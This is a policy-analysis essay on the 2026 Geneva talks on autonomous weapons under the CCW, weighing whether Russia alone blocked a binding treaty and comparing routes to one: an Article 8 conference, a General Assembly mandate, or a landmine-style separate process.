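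News reports support the outline of his account. Reuters saw a draft on Friday that asked states to "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", which is close to the wording he gives for that afternoon. The Straits Times also reported that Russia repeatedly took the floor to raise objections and propose small amendments, and that Russian and American delegates crowded around the Swiss president, Julien Thöni, as the deadline approached. Politico confirmed that the final decision used the word "elaborate" and did not mention a legally binding instrument.

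Reuters understood the draft it saw to put off binding rules, but according to Løvold, a protocol, which would be binding, was still under discussion that night. Reuters and Løvold may have seen different drafts. Løvold is the only source for the wording after midnight, and he reports Russia's objections to it only as hearsay.

He also says little about the Europeans. According to Stanciuc, France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. So two of the larger EU countries were prepared to accept roughly what the Friday-night drafts offered. The protocol may have disappeared partly because its support was less firm than the count of 98 suggests.

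### What states agreed

Under the new mandate, the expert group will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and report back in 2028. The instrument could be binding or voluntary. If the group finishes a text, states will need another consensus to adopt it as a protocol.

The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one in one respect, because the group now has to produce an instrument rather than formulate elements of one. "Elaborate" is also a stronger verb than campaigners suggest. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee negotiated a binding treaty. But its mandate specified a convention. The new CCW mandate does not specify what kind of instrument the group must elaborate, and this omission matters more than the loss of "negotiate".

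Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Ziegler (2026) was less enthusiastic, as the title *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* indicates.

In October, van Rooijen had asked for a mandate with a date, the word "negotiation" and a binding result. The mandate has a date but lacks the other two, and her coalition called it "watered-down". On 21 November, she said that autonomous weapons technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle", was already in use on the battlefield and that delay was putting civilians at risk.

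Her point about urgency is fair, but AI in the targeting cycle includes more than autonomous weapons. It also includes software that suggests targets for an officer to approve, which a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves might not cover. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones had struck targets independently in a few cases. ABC News reported that widespread use has not yet begun.

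Stop Killer Robots had told states to reject a mandate like this one, but none did. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared ending up with nothing. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands", the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said on the Friday. Some campaigners thought leaving with nothing would have been better, and the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) immediately called for the issue to be taken elsewhere.

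### Whether Russia alone blocked the treaty

Many accounts of the week blame Russia. It blocked the agenda, and if Løvold is right about the early hours of Saturday, it was also the country that refused the word "negotiate". Delegates reportedly heard that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

By 2:00 the draft no longer promised a treaty. Russia was now refusing to negotiate an instrument whose legal force states would settle later. Supporters of a binding protocol had given it up earlier in the night to win over both the United States and Russia. The United States had voted against the UN resolution three weeks before and had come to Geneva with a plan for a voluntary text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to both countries. In September, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and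 Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) had described opposition from the same two countries.

Consensus makes it hard to say how the others would have acted. Once Russia had objected, no other opponent needed to, and there was no vote to record who agreed with it. The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Turkey could resist binding rules in closed meetings and leave Russia to take the blame. If Russia had given way, one of them might have objected in its place, or each might have found it too embarrassing to be the only country stopping a treaty. The United States would probably have objected to a binding protocol, but it is less certain that it would have held out alone against the word "negotiate".

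## Ways to negotiate a treaty if CCW states cannot agree

Governments that want a treaty could start writing one without Russian or American consent by using a majority procedure in the CCW's text, getting a mandate from the UN General Assembly, or setting up separate negotiations, as others did for landmines.

### What van Rooijen and the coalition have said about other forums

Van Rooijen has talked more about the need for a treaty than about where states should negotiate it. On 12 May 2025, at the UN consultations in New York, outside the CCW, she said that "the time has come to negotiate and adopt a treaty", as Common Dreams reported. In the quoted remark, she did not call on states to leave the CCW. In her signed message in Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, she credited the CCW talks with laying "a strong foundation" and looked to the Review Conference for action. She also directed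 her October 2026 demand for a negotiating mandate at that conference.

After the conference, on 21 November 2026, van Rooijen warned about the consequences of delay. Løvold quoted the warning that day, and Deen (2026) quoted it three days later in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Neither reported that she called for the talks to be moved, but this is limited evidence that she didn't, because both relied on the same sentence.

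Stop Killer Robots has been more explicit in unsigned papers. In its August 2026 briefing, it told states that the procedural route or forum was "less important than starting the process itself". It asked for a CCW mandate first and suggested the majority procedure if consensus failed. It said that if some states did not want to take part, those that "still value international law must undertake it nevertheless".

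That comes close to endorsing a treaty among willing states, but Stop Killer Robots kept other routes open and did not tell anyone to abandon the CCW. In November 2025, it had even urged supporters of humanitarian law to resist efforts to undermine the convention. Ziegler reports that the coalition criticized the November 2026 outcome as disappointing and the lowest common denominator, which is not a call to leave.

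Others, including the Future of Life Institute, did call for negotiating outside the CCW. Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules "elsewhere". Paul Hannon, commenting under Løvold's article, agreed that the pathways to a treaty "do not lead through the CCW".

After an earlier round of Geneva talks failed, Verity Coyle of Amnesty International asked committed states to lead "an external process", according to Amnesty International UK. In December 2021, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots saw "new hope" for treaty negotiations in 2022, but none began that year.

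Governments may now be more willing to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. In March 2026 the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Review Conference could not agree. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to leave the CCW framework. But he thought a separate process would depend on what the CCW achieved in 2027 and 2028.

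Some treaty supporters seem content to wait. Switzerland was one of the 42 states that said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, yet its foreign ministry welcomed the new mandate as "a significant step forward".

### A conference called under Article 8

The majority procedure is in Article 8 of the CCW and has three steps:

1. One or more state parties send a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who acts as the convention's depositary, or official keeper.
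2. The Secretary-General passes it to all the parties and asks whether they want a conference.
3. If a majority agree, which now means at least 65 of 128, the Secretary-General convenes a conference and invites all states, including those outside the CCW.

No single government can stop the conference from meeting, but 65 must agree to it, and failing to answer the letter does not count as agreement. In August 2026, the coalition counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate from the expert group's text. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, it counted 70 in favour of negotiations, so the proposal would fail if six of them changed their minds.

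Some of the 70 may be doubtful. France and Germany both signed the 42-state declaration, but neither insisted on a binding protocol in November. But Automated Decision Research quotes the declaration as saying that its signatories were ready for negotiations "within the CCW". Of the three routes, only an Article 8 conference would meet that condition.

It is less clear that the conference could adopt a protocol by vote. Article 8 lets it agree on one "with the full participation of all States represented", and states must adopt the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". The article mentions neither consensus nor voting for adopting a protocol. States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so Russia would presumably argue that a new protocol needs consensus too. CCW practice supports this argument, since states adopted both later protocols by consensus.

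Supporters could answer that "in the same manner" means only at a diplomatic conference, and that such conferences set their own rules. They could cite the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make treaties. Under that convention, a conference adopts a text by a vote of two-thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule.

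Both readings of the text are plausible. So Article 8 avoids the veto on starting negotiations, but supporters might still face a veto at the end. The first dispute would probably be over the conference's rules of procedure.

A protocol adopted this way would, like any other, bind only the countries that consented to it. A country outside the CCW would also have to join the convention.

### A mandate from the General Assembly

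The General Assembly decides by vote, and no country has a veto. In December 2016, it voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference the following year to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The nuclear-armed states did not attend. The conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining. The treaty came into force in January 2021, after 50 countries had ratified it.

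A group of states would first have to propose a resolution convening such a conference on autonomous weapons. If the Assembly treated this as an important question, the resolution would need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so opponents could block it with just over a third. If the conference used the same rule, they could block the treaty text with the same share. Like a CCW protocol, the treaty would bind only countries that joined it.

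The Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, in which all UN members sit, votes on a resolution in October or November, and the full Assembly votes again in December, so reports often give two totals for the same resolution. In 2024, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gave the committee total. The total rose to 166 in the full Assembly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added their votes, as *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* explains.

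| Year | Votes in favour | Main request or decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 in the full Assembly | A report from the Secretary-General and a place on the next year's agenda |
| 2024 | 161 in committee, 166 in the full Assembly | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 in committee, 164 in the full Assembly | That the CCW finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 | 163 in committee | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

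Opposition has stayed small. Human Rights Watch (2024) recorded four votes against and 11 abstentions in December 2023. The committee vote in November 2024 had three against and 13 abstentions, and the one a year later had five against and eight abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). More importantly, the United States voted for the first two resolutions but against the next two.

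The New York consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Stop Killer Robots described them as the first international meeting at the UN in New York specifically on autonomous weapon systems. Every UN member could attend, including those outside the CCW, and 96 states took part. Van Rooijen made her appeal for a treaty on the first day.

The meeting had no power to negotiate. Supporters might have used it as the first step towards a treaty conference under the Assembly, but the next resolution sent the work back to the CCW. The 2026 resolution did the same, although it called for the CCW to negotiate.

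None of these votes could create a treaty. General Assembly resolutions express the members' will but do not bind them, as Computer Weekly (2023) pointed out when the first one passed the committee. These resolutions also did not convene a treaty conference, and even if one had, states would still have had to agree on a text and ratify it.

Many countries that vote for a treaty do not join it. Of the 122 that voted for the nuclear ban in 2017, well over a third had not joined eight years later. Some of the 163 that backed the 2026 resolution would probably also hesitate to join a treaty, especially since they were voting for talks in a forum where the major powers have a veto. A resolution to negotiate without that veto would be a better test of support for a treaty, and it would almost certainly get fewer votes.

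### A separate treaty among willing states

Willing governments can also negotiate outside both the CCW and the Assembly. Typically, one of them announces a goal and invites any country that shares it to join. The group drafts a text at a series of meetings, adopts it at a final conference and opens it for signature.

States negotiated the landmine treaty outside the CCW. In May 1996 CCW states tightened their protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, which are designed to explode when a person comes near or steps on them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea. It did not get them and did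 not sign, but 122 countries signed that December.

Norway followed a similar plan for cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. It started the "Oslo Process" after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and 107 countries adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Rauf had this process in mind as a model for autonomous weapons.

CCW states kept discussing cluster munitions throughout Norway's process, and their attempt at a weaker protocol did not collapse until 2011. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore start talks elsewhere without leaving the CCW or waiting for the expert group's report in 2028. But governments with few disarmament diplomats might struggle to staff both sets of talks.

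A separate treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, and they would not have to be CCW parties. States outside the process could not veto the treaty, though they could press their allies to stay away. The process would more likely fail because no government was willing to lead it and pay for much of the work. Austria, Brazil and the five other states that wanted negotiations in 2027 are obvious candidates to lead it, but Løvold reports that their joint proposal was for a CCW protocol.

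### Would a treaty affect countries that refuse to join?

The main objection to a treaty made outside the CCW is that it would not restrain Russia, the United States or Israel, which would probably stay out. This is a serious problem, although those countries could also refuse to join a CCW protocol.

Campaigners reply that a treaty sets a norm that outsiders come to respect. Manufacturers and investors can help bring this about. The American company Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, although the United States had not joined the ban. Textron said the political climate had made it difficult to get foreign sales approved. Stop Killer Robots is already trying something similar. In 2025 it and Etica Funds launched a statement through which investors could support a treaty on autonomous weapons.

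The landmine treaty offers some support for this reply. The United States never joined, but it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 it said it would stop using them outside Korea. The treaty cannot be the only reason, because the United States had halted exports in 1992, five years before the treaty. The restraint was also easy to undo. The first Trump administration lifted the restrictions in 2020. President Biden restored them in 2022, but in November 2024 he approved sending such mines to Ukraine, which had joined the ban.

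Russia is a much clearer case for the objection. It also stayed out of the treaty, and whatever stigma the treaty created has not stopped it from laying mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the treaty, and all five had left by late February 2026. Each borders Russia and cited the threat from it. Their departure suggests a stronger version of the objection, that a treaty can fail to restrain a hostile power outside it and still restrain that power's neighbours, who may eventually decide that membership is too dangerous. Still, Norway also borders Russia and stayed in, as did more than 150 other countries. The withdrawals show how fear of Russia weakened the ban in one region, but they are weak evidence of its influence elsewhere.

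Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to stigmatise than mines. By 1997 many armies considered anti-personnel mines dispensable, whereas Deen reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Hegseth was describing all drones, including the many with human pilots, but armies that depend on drones have a strong reason to want more autonomy, particularly where jamming cuts the pilot's signal.

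Violations would also be harder to prove. Investigators who dig up an anti-personnel mine know that someone has used a banned weapon, but they may not be able to tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or the drone's software chose the target. The same model might be able to operate either way.

However, the coalition's proposed treaty would restrict countries like Finland and Poland less than the landmine ban did. They could still use autonomous weapons against tanks and radars, subject to rules on human control. They would have to give up autonomous weapons that target people, a prohibition van Rooijen asked the expert group for in 2025. If Russian infantry were advancing, they would be more likely to reconsider this prohibition than the treaty's other rules.
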